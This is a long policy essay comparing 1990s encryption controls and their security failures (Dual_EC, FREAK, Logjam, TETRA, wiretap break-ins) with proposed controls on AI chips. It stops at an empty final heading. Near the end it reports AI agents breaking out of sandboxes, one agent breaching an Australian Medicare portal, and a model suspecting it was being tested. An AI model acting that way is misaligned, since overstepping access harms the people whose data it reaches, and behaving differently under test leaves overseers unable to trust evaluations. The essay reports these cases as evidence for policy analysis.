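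Nvidia's next announcement made it much more believable. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due to face questions in Congress about advanced chips reaching China, the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its records supported audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia would also continue to inspect customers' sites. Nvidia said the free tool was meant to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool judges location partly from signal delays, as in the Singapore example, and partly from technical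 data that the servers report (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

One hundred thousand chips would fill five of the large clusters that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024, so tracking at scale is no longer hypothetical. The tool is still unproven against owners who try to fool it, since most of those chips belong to customers who chose to install it. Clipper also worked well between people who followed the rules, and Blaze found its flaw only when he acted like someone who would break them. An equivalent test for chips would let outside researchers attack the location check and publish the results, as the NSA allowed Blaze to do with Clipper.

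### How close is the comparison with Clipper?

Each mechanism depends on a secret, such as the key that identifies a chip or the key used to sign its licence. Stealing some of these secrets would do much more damage than stealing others.

| Mechanism | What it lets the controlling company or government do | What a thief could do with the secret | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper's key escrow | Read a user's calls | Read the calls secretly, including recorded ones | Sold from 1993, then abandoned |
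| Location check | Find the rough position of a chip | Make a smuggled chip appear to be elsewhere | In use on over 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| Usage reporting | See how much work a chip does, and perhaps what kind | Learn about a company's projects or its customers | Owners monitor their own chips; reporting to governments is a proposal |
| Expiring licence | Refuse to renew permission to run | Give smuggled chips permission | Foster plans a bill for 2027 |
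| Remote disabling | Stop a chip at any time | Stop other people's chips | Proposal |

A location check has little in common with key escrow. The server learns where a chip is and how quickly it answered, but receives no messages, training data or model weights. If someone steals the chip's key, the control fails for that chip, but nobody's private data leaks. The software around the check needs more care, because Fleet Intelligence also lets customers monitor their chips' performance, and a detailed performance record can suggest what a company is working on. A law could require the location result without the performance data.

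Chip controls also avoid much of the complexity that worried Abelson and colleagues. Key recovery could have involved thousands of products, tens of thousands of police agencies and millions of users. By contrast, a few companies make advanced AI chips, they sell mostly to large organisations, and a single US department enforces the export rules. If chip licences lasted for several months, officials could also keep the signing key offline, split it among several people and take days to decide on a renewal. The two-hour deadline for police requests would have ruled out those precautions for key recovery. Sastry and colleagues similarly proposed requiring several parties to agree before a very large training run could go ahead.

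Remote disabling loses that advantage if it is meant to stop something dangerous in an emergency, because someone must be able to send the command at once. It also concentrates secrets more dangerously than Clipper did. Because Nvidia dominates the market, a foreign intelligence service that stole a key for disabling all its recent chips could shut down a large part of the world's AI computing in a crisis. A theft of escrowed keys might go unnoticed for years, whereas this theft would become obvious once the damage had begun. Repairs would be slow if the flaw was in the chip itself. Giving each chip its own key, or limiting how many chips could be disabled in a day, would reduce the danger but slow the response.

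Chip controls are also harder to avoid than Clipper was, because people who disliked Clipper could download other encryption. A company that dislikes tracking can still buy chips from another supplier, though, much like the foreign customers in Abelson and colleagues' argument. According to Parameter, a financial news site, Beijing cautioned Nvidia about adding security vulnerabilities to its products, and Chinese officials blocked domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia's hardware after national security reviews. China had commercial reasons to favour its own chip makers, so its stated worry may have been partly a pretext. But a real disabling switch would make the worry reasonable, and buyers in friendly countries would share it.

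Other governments could demand the same power. A country that hosts a large data centre might insist on being able to switch it off, as countries might have insisted on their own escrowed keys. At home, an official with the power to refuse licence renewals could pressure any AI company that disagreed with the government, as Anthropic has with the Pentagon. A company that loses an export licence can keep using the computers it already has, but if its chips needed a renewable licence to run, it could lose the use of those too, possibly before a judge heard its case. Foster's planned bill would need to settle who may refuse a renewal, on what grounds, and whether the chips keep running during an appeal.

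## Which cryptography controls survived, and the security failures traced to them

The analyses of Clipper and key recovery were mostly predictions, but some controls from the 1990s are still in force, and others left weak encryption in products that people kept using for decades. The surviving laws are evidence of which kinds of control governments can keep, and the later security failures are a partial record of the harm such controls do.

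### What exporters still have to do

The United States never took encryption off its export lists completely. The office in charge, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sorts products by sensitivity. Since a June 2010 rule, companies have not had to wait for a technical review before exporting less sensitive products. They classify these products themselves and report them after shipping.

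According to BIS's *Annual self-classification*, the report is a spreadsheet with 12 columns, due by 1 February, and a company lists each product only once. The columns include the type of product and whether any of its encryption parts came from abroad. A copy goes to a reviewer at Fort Meade, the army base in Maryland where the NSA has its headquarters. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742* still contained the requirement in July 2026. Since 2021, most people who publish encryption source code have not had to email the bureau unless the code uses a non-standard cipher.

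The rules are stricter for fast network equipment, police radios, quantum cryptography and tools for breaking into networks. BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* requires a company to file a classification request for these products and to wait 30 days before selling them to many customers. BIS can pause the 30-day count while it gathers information. Companies must also report many of these sales twice a year, and they still need a licence to sell some of the products to foreign governments outside a list of favoured countries. The old rule about "sockets" also survives, so a product with an "open cryptographic interface" still needs a licence for export to much of the world.

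None of this relaxation applies to a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea. It also doesn't let a company give controlled source code to citizens of those countries, so the idea of a deemed export survives too.

Other exporting countries have similar rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 member governments. Its control list covers encryption with keys longer than 56 bits but exempts most mass-market products. The members dropped their 64-bit limit on those products in December 2000. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

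The remaining US rules can hardly keep strong encryption from anyone outside the embargoed countries, but they keep the NSA informed about new products. The National Research Council identified this in 1996 as one of the two purposes of the controls.

### Networks and accounts that must stay readable

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994, while the government was promoting Clipper. It requires telephone companies to build their networks so that they can isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to police who have a court order. The Federal Communications Commission extended it in 2005 to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. A company employee must take part in switching on each tap. Customers remain free to encrypt what they send, and the company has to decrypt it only if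 the company provided the encryption and holds the key.

British law goes further. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the home secretary can serve a company with a "technical capability notice", an order to build or keep the means of handing over data. The notice can require the company to maintain its ability to remove encryption that it applied itself. A judge must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal that the notice exists.

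Apple received such a notice about its online storage service, iCloud. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the stored data even under a court order. Apple withdrew the setting from British users in February 2025. After objections from American politicians, including President Trump, Britain narrowed its demand to British users. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Apple had challenged that version as well.

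For almost two years ministers refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the only British court that can hear certain national security cases, stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, the judges reasoned that confirmation would tell adversaries nothing they could not find elsewhere. The government replied that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has had for years. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and will hear that question in the first half of 2027. *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026) also covers a complaint by two individuals and the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty.

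Australia adopted similar powers in 2018. Its agencies can ask a company for help, order it to help using capabilities it already has, or order it to build new ones. The law covers almost any business or developer whose software has users in Australia, and revealing an order is punishable by up to five years in prison. But the law forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", meaning roughly one that affects a whole class of technology instead of a particular target. The government's annual reports for the first few years recorded dozens of police requests for voluntary help and no orders to build anything. Those reports don't cover the domestic intelligence agency's use of the law.

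In the European Union, the dispute is about searching messages for images of child sexual abuse. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced services to scan even end-to-end encrypted chats, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys. A separate, temporary law let companies scan voluntarily. The European Parliament rejected its renewal by 311 votes to 228 on 26 March 2026, according to the Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations. The law lapsed on 3 April. In July the EU restored it until 3 April 2028 but explicitly excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *EU extends interim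 rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

The permanent law was still under negotiation in early December 2026. Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content, and at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover new images and the grooming of children as well as known images, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The Parliament wanted to limit searches to particular suspects, with a judge's approval.

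Then a leaked document showed that Ireland, which was chairing the talks for the governments, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it (Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, but Reuter considered this far from certain.

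### What the surviving controls have in common

One might expect a control to last if it binds a few licensed companies, asks them for notice more often than permission, and leaves alone the software that people install for themselves. The surviving controls fit that description unevenly:

| Control | Who must act | What the law asks for | Effect on encryption that users add themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
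| US yearly report | Exporters of ordinary encryption products | Notice | None |
| US review of sensitive products | Makers of network equipment, police radios and similar goods | A review, and sometimes a licence | None |
| US embargoes | Anyone under US export law | Permission, which officials rarely grant | People in those countries lose American products |
| CALEA | Telephone and broadband companies | Equipment that can tap a line | None |
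| British notices | Any communications company the home secretary chooses | Continued ability to supply readable data | None, but a company may withdraw encryption it offered |
| Australian notices | Almost any provider or developer with users in Australia | Technical help, sometimes with new tools | None |
| EU temporary scanning rules | Companies that choose to scan | Safeguards for those that do | None; end-to-end encrypted messages are exempt until April 2028 |

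No surviving control in the table stops people in the United States, Britain, Australia or the EU from installing strong encryption. If client-side scanning became law in the EU and spread to most messaging apps, it would clearly break that pattern.

The number of companies a control covers matters less than expected, since the American reporting requirement applies to a great many exporters and the Australian law to even more businesses. The reporting requirement probably survives because exporters can comply with so little effort. The distinction between notice and permission helps explain which export controls survived, but it doesn't fit CALEA or the British and Australian powers, which order companies to build or keep something. Those laws bind companies that governments can find and punish. Vermeer similarly found that effective regulation tends to focus on physical assets.

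These seven controls cannot prove any of this, because there are so few of them and they were chosen for having survived. CALEA, for instance, came with up to $500 million to reimburse telephone companies, and that money may explain its survival just as well as its design does. The Apple order is the most serious exception among the open laws. It took a protection away from ordinary customers, and the government tried to keep the order's existence secret.

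### A standard with a hidden key

Secrecy also allowed a form of control that no legislature had approved. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four ways to generate them, including Dual_EC, which the NSA had promoted. Dual_EC uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is impractical.

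At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the result's horizontal coordinate as its random output. It then multiplies *P* by *s* and uses that horizontal coordinate as the next secret number. Suppose the designer had picked the points so that *P* = *dQ*, and had kept *d*. Then

*sP* = *s*(*dQ*) = *d*(*sQ*)

The generator outputs all but 16 bits of the coordinate of *sQ*. An eavesdropper who knows *d* can try all 65,536 possibilities, multiply each candidate point by *d*, and get the generator's next secret number. The eavesdropper can then predict every later output and any keys made from it.

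Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, described a programme for influencing encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in a widely used toolkit. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody has published *d*, so the evidence that the NSA holds it is circumstantial, but few cryptographers now doubt that it does.

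The worst consequence came from an intruder at Juniper Networks, an American company that used Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own choice of *Q*. In December 2015 Juniper disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. Stephen Checkoway and other researchers worked out that the intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* in 2012. Anyone who knew the *d* that matched the new *Q* could decrypt the private traffic of Juniper's customers. Changing that one constant was enough to take over the way in that Dual_EC already provided, so the intruder did not have to design one.

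Dual_EC does not count as a lasting control because it bound no company by law, gave no notice and weakened encryption inside products that customers trusted. It does make it more believable that the NSA gave up the export limits partly because it was finding other ways to read traffic. But Dual_EC came several years after 1999, so it is weak evidence of what officials expected then.

### Export keys fifteen years later

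Export-grade encryption caused security problems long after companies had stopped needing it. Export rules in the 1990s limited secret keys to 40 bits and the RSA keys that protected them to 512 bits. Browsers and web servers therefore included an export mode so that American servers could communicate with foreign customers' browsers. The mode had no purpose after January 2000, but many operators never switched it off.

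In March 2015 researchers from France, Spain and Microsoft announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request the export mode, and the server replied with a 512-bit key. Apple's Safari and several other browsers accepted the key, though they should have refused one they had not asked for. The attacker could factor it in under eight hours with about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers kept the same export key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who factored one key could decrypt many connections.

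University of Michigan researchers scanned the internet and found that about 37% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA keys. The NSA's public website was among the vulnerable sites.

Two months later David Adrian and 13 colleagues published Logjam, a related attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two computers use a large prime number that can be public. The export version used a 512-bit prime, and a flaw in the internet standard itself kept the browser from noticing that an attacker had switched the connection to that version. Most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime. Adrian's team did that part for one common prime in a week, and could then break each connection in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular sites offering secure connections still accepted the export version. Of the vulnerable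 servers, 82% shared a single prime, so one week of computing exposed about 7% of the popular sites.

These scans are unusually good evidence because they counted vulnerable machines directly, though they did not count victims. Nobody has shown that criminals or spies used either attack before the researchers announced it, but a careful attacker would have left few traces. The export rules were not the only cause, since FREAK also needed a programming error and Logjam a flaw in the standard. Still, neither attack would have worked if the servers had dropped the weak mode.

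### Radios, exchanges and wiretap rooms

Police and emergency services in more than 100 countries use TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s. Its designers kept the ciphers secret. In 2023 three researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue published an analysis of one, TEA1, which they had extracted from a radio. TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but first compresses it to 32 bits. That leaves 4.3 billion possibilities, 1/256 as many as a 40-bit export key has, and an ordinary laptop could try them all in about a minute.

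The European institute behind the standard rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength. That makes TETRA a clear case of a 1990s limit surviving in working equipment. Some police forces and operators of power and transport systems relied on the cipher, and buyers who thought it was an 80-bit cipher had no way to learn otherwise. Radios can stay in service for decades, and replacing a cipher may mean replacing or updating every handset. In 2025 the same researchers reported that an extra layer of encryption sold for some TETRA radios cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

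In the other two cases, intruders targeted systems for lawful wiretapping. Vodafone's Greek network ran on telephone exchanges made by Ericsson. A 2003 software update installed wiretapping functions, but Vodafone had not bought the component that would have handled police requests and recorded every tap. In August 2004 intruders planted software that used the dormant functions to send copies of calls to 14 prepaid phones. They listened in on more than 100 people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several senior ministers. Ericsson found the software in March 2005 after customers complained about undelivered text messages. Vodafone removed it at once, which probably warned the intruders and made them harder to trace. A Greek regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million.

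The American case was much larger. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government, had broken into American telephone companies and reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The following month the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about law enforcement requests. By the end of December the White House had counted nine American telecommunications companies among the victims. In August 2025 the FBI said the wider campaign had affected about 200 American organisations and 80 countries. In response to the hacks, officials who had for years asked for access to encrypted data advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

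Only some of this can be attributed to CALEA. The group usually got in through known faults in network equipment, and telephone companies would have held call records even without a wiretap law. The harm most clearly connected to CALEA is the exposure of surveillance requests, from which a foreign intelligence service could learn which of its agents the FBI had noticed. In Athens the connection is much closer, because the intruders used the wiretap functions themselves.

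Together with the Juniper break-in, these two cases show that attackers look for access systems and sometimes use them. They don't show whether the access was worth having. American police used the same wiretap systems lawfully for 30 years, and a count of break-ins leaves out the crimes police solved with them. The EU's gap in voluntary scanning between April and July 2026 may eventually show one benefit more clearly, if companies stopped scanning and investigators can compare the months before and after. The count of failures is also incomplete. TEA1 was in use for over 20 years before outsiders could test it, and other weakened products may still be in use.

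### Expiry dates and likely targets

An AI rule could easily create something like the export mode. Chip makers might have to build a slower setting for certain countries, or accept an old form of location check while customers update their equipment. The rule should set a date by which manufacturers must remove the setting, and provide money to search for machines that still have it. In 2015 researchers found the old export keys by scanning the public internet, but data centres mostly keep their chips behind private networks that outsiders cannot scan, so an inspector would need a right to test them. A removal date is also useless if the weakness is built into the hardware, as it was in older radios, so any temporary setting should be in software that the manufacturer can update.

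Regulators would also need to plan for spies to attack the access system. A register showing where tens of thousands of AI chips are would help a government planning sabotage or theft, and records from customer checks could reveal which companies were preparing large training runs. Holding less information and deleting it early would limit what an intruder could take. Greece's experience also suggests leaving out functions that nobody has authorised. If a law requires only location checks, for example, chips should not ship with a dormant off switch.

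Someone other than the operator should be able to see when officials use such a system. The Greek intruders went unnoticed for about seven months partly because the software that would have recorded their taps was missing. For AI chips, a log that both the owner and an independent inspector could read would make a stolen key or a secret order easier to notice. In Britain, though, the law might forbid the company to explain what it had found.

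## Claims about danger checked against official figures

The break-ins in Athens and at American telephone companies are among the harms of built-in police access. Whether the benefits outweigh such harms depends largely on how often encryption keeps the police from evidence they need. The FBI has called this a grave threat since the 1990s, and since 2000 American courts have counted the wiretaps that encryption defeated. The count was zero for more than a decade, then rose so fast that the FBI's warnings look much more credible now than when Congress first heard them.

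### Drug cartels, kidnappers and key recovery

In March 1995 Louis Freeh, then the FBI's director, told a House committee that "drug cartels, terrorists, and kidnappers" would soon use telephones without fear of wiretaps. A slide from MIT CSAIL quotes the passage. *Encryption* (Freeh, 1997), his statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, added spies and violent gangs. Freeh also described two crimes that wiretaps or similar surveillance had helped to stop: a plot to bomb the United Nations building and two road tunnels in New York, and a plan by two men to kidnap, molest and kill a boy. Both cases were good evidence that surveillance can save lives, but Freeh did not say that encryption had hindered either investigation.

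Freeh gave four examples of the harm that encryption was already doing. Russian intelligence had told the spy Aldrich Ames to encrypt his files. A terrorist arrested in Manila had encrypted files about a plot to blow up 11 airliners. A suspect had sent encrypted child pornography over the internet, and a drug trafficker had used a telephone encryption device. The drug case was the only one in which he mentioned that encryption had frustrated investigators.

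FBI Director Louis Freeh said that encryption had frustrated 5 of the bureau's court-approved wiretaps in 1995 and 12 in 1996. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *2000 Wiretap Report* lists 1,190 completed criminal wiretaps for 2000, so 12 would be about 1% of a year's total. Freeh also said that computer cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 20 to 140 in three years. That count mixed strong encryption with ordinary password protection, which was often easy to break.

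But Freeh was mainly making a prediction, and he wanted Congress to act before strong encryption became common. In early September 1997, according to *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow* (Farber, 1997), law enforcement officials asked a Senate panel to require key escrow in every encryption product sold in the United States, "like an airbag in a car". A week later, in *The Impact of Encryption on Public Safety* (Freeh, 1997), Freeh asked the House Intelligence Committee for products that police could decrypt immediately. He conceded that no policy would keep unbreakable encryption from every criminal.

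The committee gave him most of what he wanted. It turned a bill that would have protected the right to sell encryption into a mandate for immediate access to readable text. Under the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997* (1997), anyone who sold a product without that access after 31 January 2000 could have gone to prison for up to five years. If the government sued a manufacturer, the judge would have had to issue a temporary restraining order automatically. The manufacturer could have had the proceedings closed to the public, and discussing them would then have been contempt of court.

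Later that month the House Commerce Committee rejected a similar mandate by 35 votes to 16, according to a Reuters report that Mauch (1997) relayed in *OFFTOPIC*. The version of the bill it approved, which appears in a report published by the U.S. Congress, would have required the Attorney General to record the cases in which encryption had obstructed the Justice Department. The record would have been classified, with an unclassified summary for any member of Congress who asked. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that keeping the record would cost between $500,000 and $1 million a year.

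Neither version became law. If the mandate had passed, it would have taken effect 17 days after the government dropped most of its export limits. Congress later required a public count of wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption, starting with 2000.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 briefly revived the idea of a mandate. Two days later Senator Judd Gregg called for a worldwide ban on encryption products without government access, and he raised the subject again on 19 September, according to EPIC's *Cryptography Policy*. By mid-October his spokesman was telling reporters that Gregg had "no intention" of introducing a bill (McCullagh, 2001, *Sen. Gregg changes his mind, won't introduce anti-encryption bill*). Congress passed broad new surveillance powers that month without limiting encryption, so even an attack on that scale did not bring back key recovery.

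### "Going dark"

Around 2010 the FBI began a new campaign called "going dark". At first encryption was a minor part of it. In *Going Dark* (Caproni, 2011), the FBI's chief lawyer told a House subcommittee that the main difficulty was internet companies that could not carry out wiretap orders. She said solving the problem would not require fundamental changes in encryption.

The official count of wiretaps misses some harm because it leaves out cases in which agents never applied for a tap. Caproni described one from 2009, when the FBI investigated a man who used a social networking site to recruit underage girls into prostitution. Agents had enough evidence to ask for a wiretap but did not apply because the site could not carry it out. They convicted him by other means, but Caproni said that without the wiretap the case was weaker, the sentence was lighter, and agents had more trouble finding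 other victims.

In September 2014 Apple announced that new iPhones would encrypt their contents by default and that it would be unable to unlock them. FBI director James Comey responded in a speech at the Brookings Institution, *Going Dark* (Comey 2014). He acknowledged that encryption was not new but said that default settings made the problem "markedly worse", because criminals who would never have installed an encryption program now had one automatically. He argued that online backups would not replace the phone, since the people with the most to hide would turn them off, and that call records show who spoke to whom but not what they said. He also argued that a suspect facing 30 years for child pornography would rather spend 30 days in jail for contempt than give up a password.

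Comey described five cases in which a phone had supplied important evidence, including the murder of a 12-year-old boy in Louisiana and a false rape accusation in Kansas. Police could read the phones in all five cases. According to PBS, when someone later asked him to name a person whom police had rescued only because they could read a phone, he could not. He replied that such cases would logically exist.

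### What the courts counted

State and federal prosecutors report their criminal wiretaps each year to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Since 2000 they have also had to report whether they encountered encryption and whether it kept them from reading what they intercepted. The 2010 figures below come from Blaze, and the 2015 figures come from Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016). The rest come from the office's own reports, the latest of which is *Wiretap Report 2025*.

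| Year | Taps that met encryption | Taps in which officials could not decipher the text |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 22, including 7 from earlier years | 4 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2018 | 220 | 192 |
| 2019 | 464 | 438 |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 |
| 2021 | 359 | 332 |
| 2022 | 478 | 441 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

The four wiretaps in the 2012 report were the first reported cases of encryption preventing police from understanding what they intercepted. Blaze had found the earlier counts of zero puzzling, since phones and websites already used a good deal of encryption. One reason for the zeros is that a mobile phone encrypted only its radio link to the nearest mast, so the telephone company could still give police the call in a form they could hear.

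End-to-end encryption closed off that route, and the figures changed once popular messaging apps turned it on for everyone. The number of state wiretaps that encountered encryption rose from 7 in 2015 to 57 in 2016, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Comey had been right about default settings, although the figures available in 2014 offered almost no evidence for this. In 2015 encryption defeated 11 of 4,148 authorised taps, or about 0.3%. In 2025 it defeated 486 of 1,735, or 28%. The true share for 2025 is probably higher, because prosecutors sent no data on 329 of those taps. Excluding them raises the share to about 35%.

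These figures cover only criminal cases, so they leave out taps aimed at foreign spies and terrorists, where the FBI's case might be strongest. They also leave out locked phones. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, told a 2015 hearing covered by The Intercept (2015) that the wiretap data were misleading because agents who expected encryption did not seek a tap. Caproni's case fits that description. But authorised wiretaps rose 17% in 2015, the year Hess said this, so agents were not giving up on taps in general. The total has since fallen by 58%, which would fit her explanation better, though at least some of the latest fall has other causes. The Drug Enforcement Administration's taps fell from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 in 2025, and the agency said it had been clearing a backlog in 2024.

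The count can exaggerate the harm too. A tap goes into the last column whether police lost one encrypted chat or everything the suspect sent, and they may have solved the case anyway. Wiretaps reported for 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of the year, 3% more than the year before, from 24% fewer taps. (A single Florida court circuit supplied 869 of those arrests, so the total can swing a lot from year to year.)

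The record partly supports both sides. If Congress had passed the 1997 mandate, Americans would have used products with built-in police access for more than a decade in which prosecutors reported no wiretap defeated by encryption. Freeh could answer that the access should have been built in during those years, before billions of phones were made without it.

### Locked phones

On 2 December 2015 a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The FBI seized an iPhone belonging to one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, but the phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. FBI Director James Comey told Congress on 9 February 2016 that the FBI could not unlock it. A week later the government obtained a court order requiring Apple to help, and Apple fought it. On 21 March, before the judge had ruled, the government reported that an outside company had shown it a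 way to unlock the phone. The method worked, and the government dropped its demand.

Hess worried that someone at the FBI had known of a way into the phone all along and had kept quiet to win a ruling against Apple. After she raised this, the FBI's inspection division referred the matter to the Justice Department's inspector general. The inspector general's report, *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), found no evidence that anyone had done so, and concluded that Comey's testimony was accurate when he gave it. But it also found that the FBI had not tried everything before it went to court. One unit had led the search for a solution, and the head of another, which worked on national security cases, started calling contractors only after a meeting on 11 February. He already knew that one of them was almost 90% of the way to a method for that kind of phone. By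 his account, the contractor finished the job at his request in about five weeks.

The head of the first unit was annoyed at the success because the case against Apple could no longer go forward, and he acknowledged asking his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" The FBI disputed that there had been any delay and said the contractor had developed the method on its own, which contradicted the testimony of the official who dealt with the contractor. A method for one model of iPhone does not open every locked phone, but the FBI had told a court that it needed Apple's help without checking with the company best placed to show that it did not.

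The FBI also counted the phones it could not open. In January 2018 its new director, Christopher Wray, said there had been 7,775 in the previous fiscal year, each tied to "a specific subject, a specific defendant, a specific victim", as the ABA Journal reported. That May the FBI admitted that the figure was wrong. Since April 2016 it had drawn on three databases and counted many phones more than once, according to WLRN's *FBI Over-Counted Encrypted Phones Connected To Crimes* (2018). The press estimated the real number at between 1,000 and 2,000, and an internal estimate was about 1,200. In the text of a speech by Attorney General Jeff Sessions, the Justice Department replaced the figure with two asterisks and a note that the correct number would be "substantially lower" (Techdirt's *DOJ, FBI Issuing Corrections To Statements, Testimony Containing Bogus Uncracked Device Numbers*, 2018).

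Comey's count for the year before had been 650, so the false figure implied a twelvefold rise. Officials repeated it to Congress and the public for about seven months, apparently without anyone asking how the number could have risen so fast. Even 1,200 would be nearly double Comey's count, but it is not much higher than the rate implied by earlier FBI figures. The FBI had told Motherboard that it failed to unlock about 500 of 4,000 devices in the six months to March 2016, or about 1,000 a year.

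### The evidence on dangerous AI

Officials and AI companies give four main reasons for controlling chips and models. An AI model might carry out cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon, give a rival state a military advantage, or escape its developers' control. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on the models, and the FBI had no equivalent experiments to draw on in the 1990s.

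Cyberattacks are the best documented of the four. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. When the EFF criticised the government's June order against Anthropic's models, it called finding and exploiting software flaws "hardly a new feat" for a language model, noted that other developers were closing the gap, and accused both the company and the government of feeding the hype. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026), a review of the public evidence by a group that tracks AI progress, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

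Much stronger evidence had appeared by December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, runs simulated company networks for them to attack. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network had no planted way in. The median cost for the newer model was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Even the institute's small, weakly defended network had not been beaten by any model until Mythos Preview did so in April.

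The institute also explained why the test was easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A company with alert security staff might defend itself better. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the EFF's suggestion that the danger was mostly hype. It supports the EFF's other point, that controls on one company's models make little sense when a competitor's models can soon do the same.

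The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and harder to interpret. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, had some teams plan an attack with a language model and others with only the internet. Experts who scored the plans found no significant difference in feasibility between the two groups. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) gave models and virologists difficult questions about laboratory problems, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, compared with 22% for the virologists. Both studies used models far weaker than today's. They also measured planning and knowledge, and a person who can answer a question about growing a virus may still fail to grow one. Developers have run later tests but understandably withhold many of the details, because a good test could itself help an attacker.

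Evidence about loss of control includes incidents that happened outside any laboratory. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving. In June one of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But OpenAI's count, like the FBI's count of phones, depends on what the organization itself notices and chooses to publish.

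Laboratory tests of the same danger are becoming harder to trust. Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. The model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of the model considered whether its alignment was being tested in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

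Claims about rival states are the hardest for outsiders to check. Even though anyone can compare published Chinese and American models, estimates of China's lag range from 90 days to a year. If anyone knows what a foreign army does with its models, or how much a delay of a few months would matter to it, it is mostly intelligence agencies. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in cryptography are also secret, but officials have confirmed that they exist.

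### What officials should have to show

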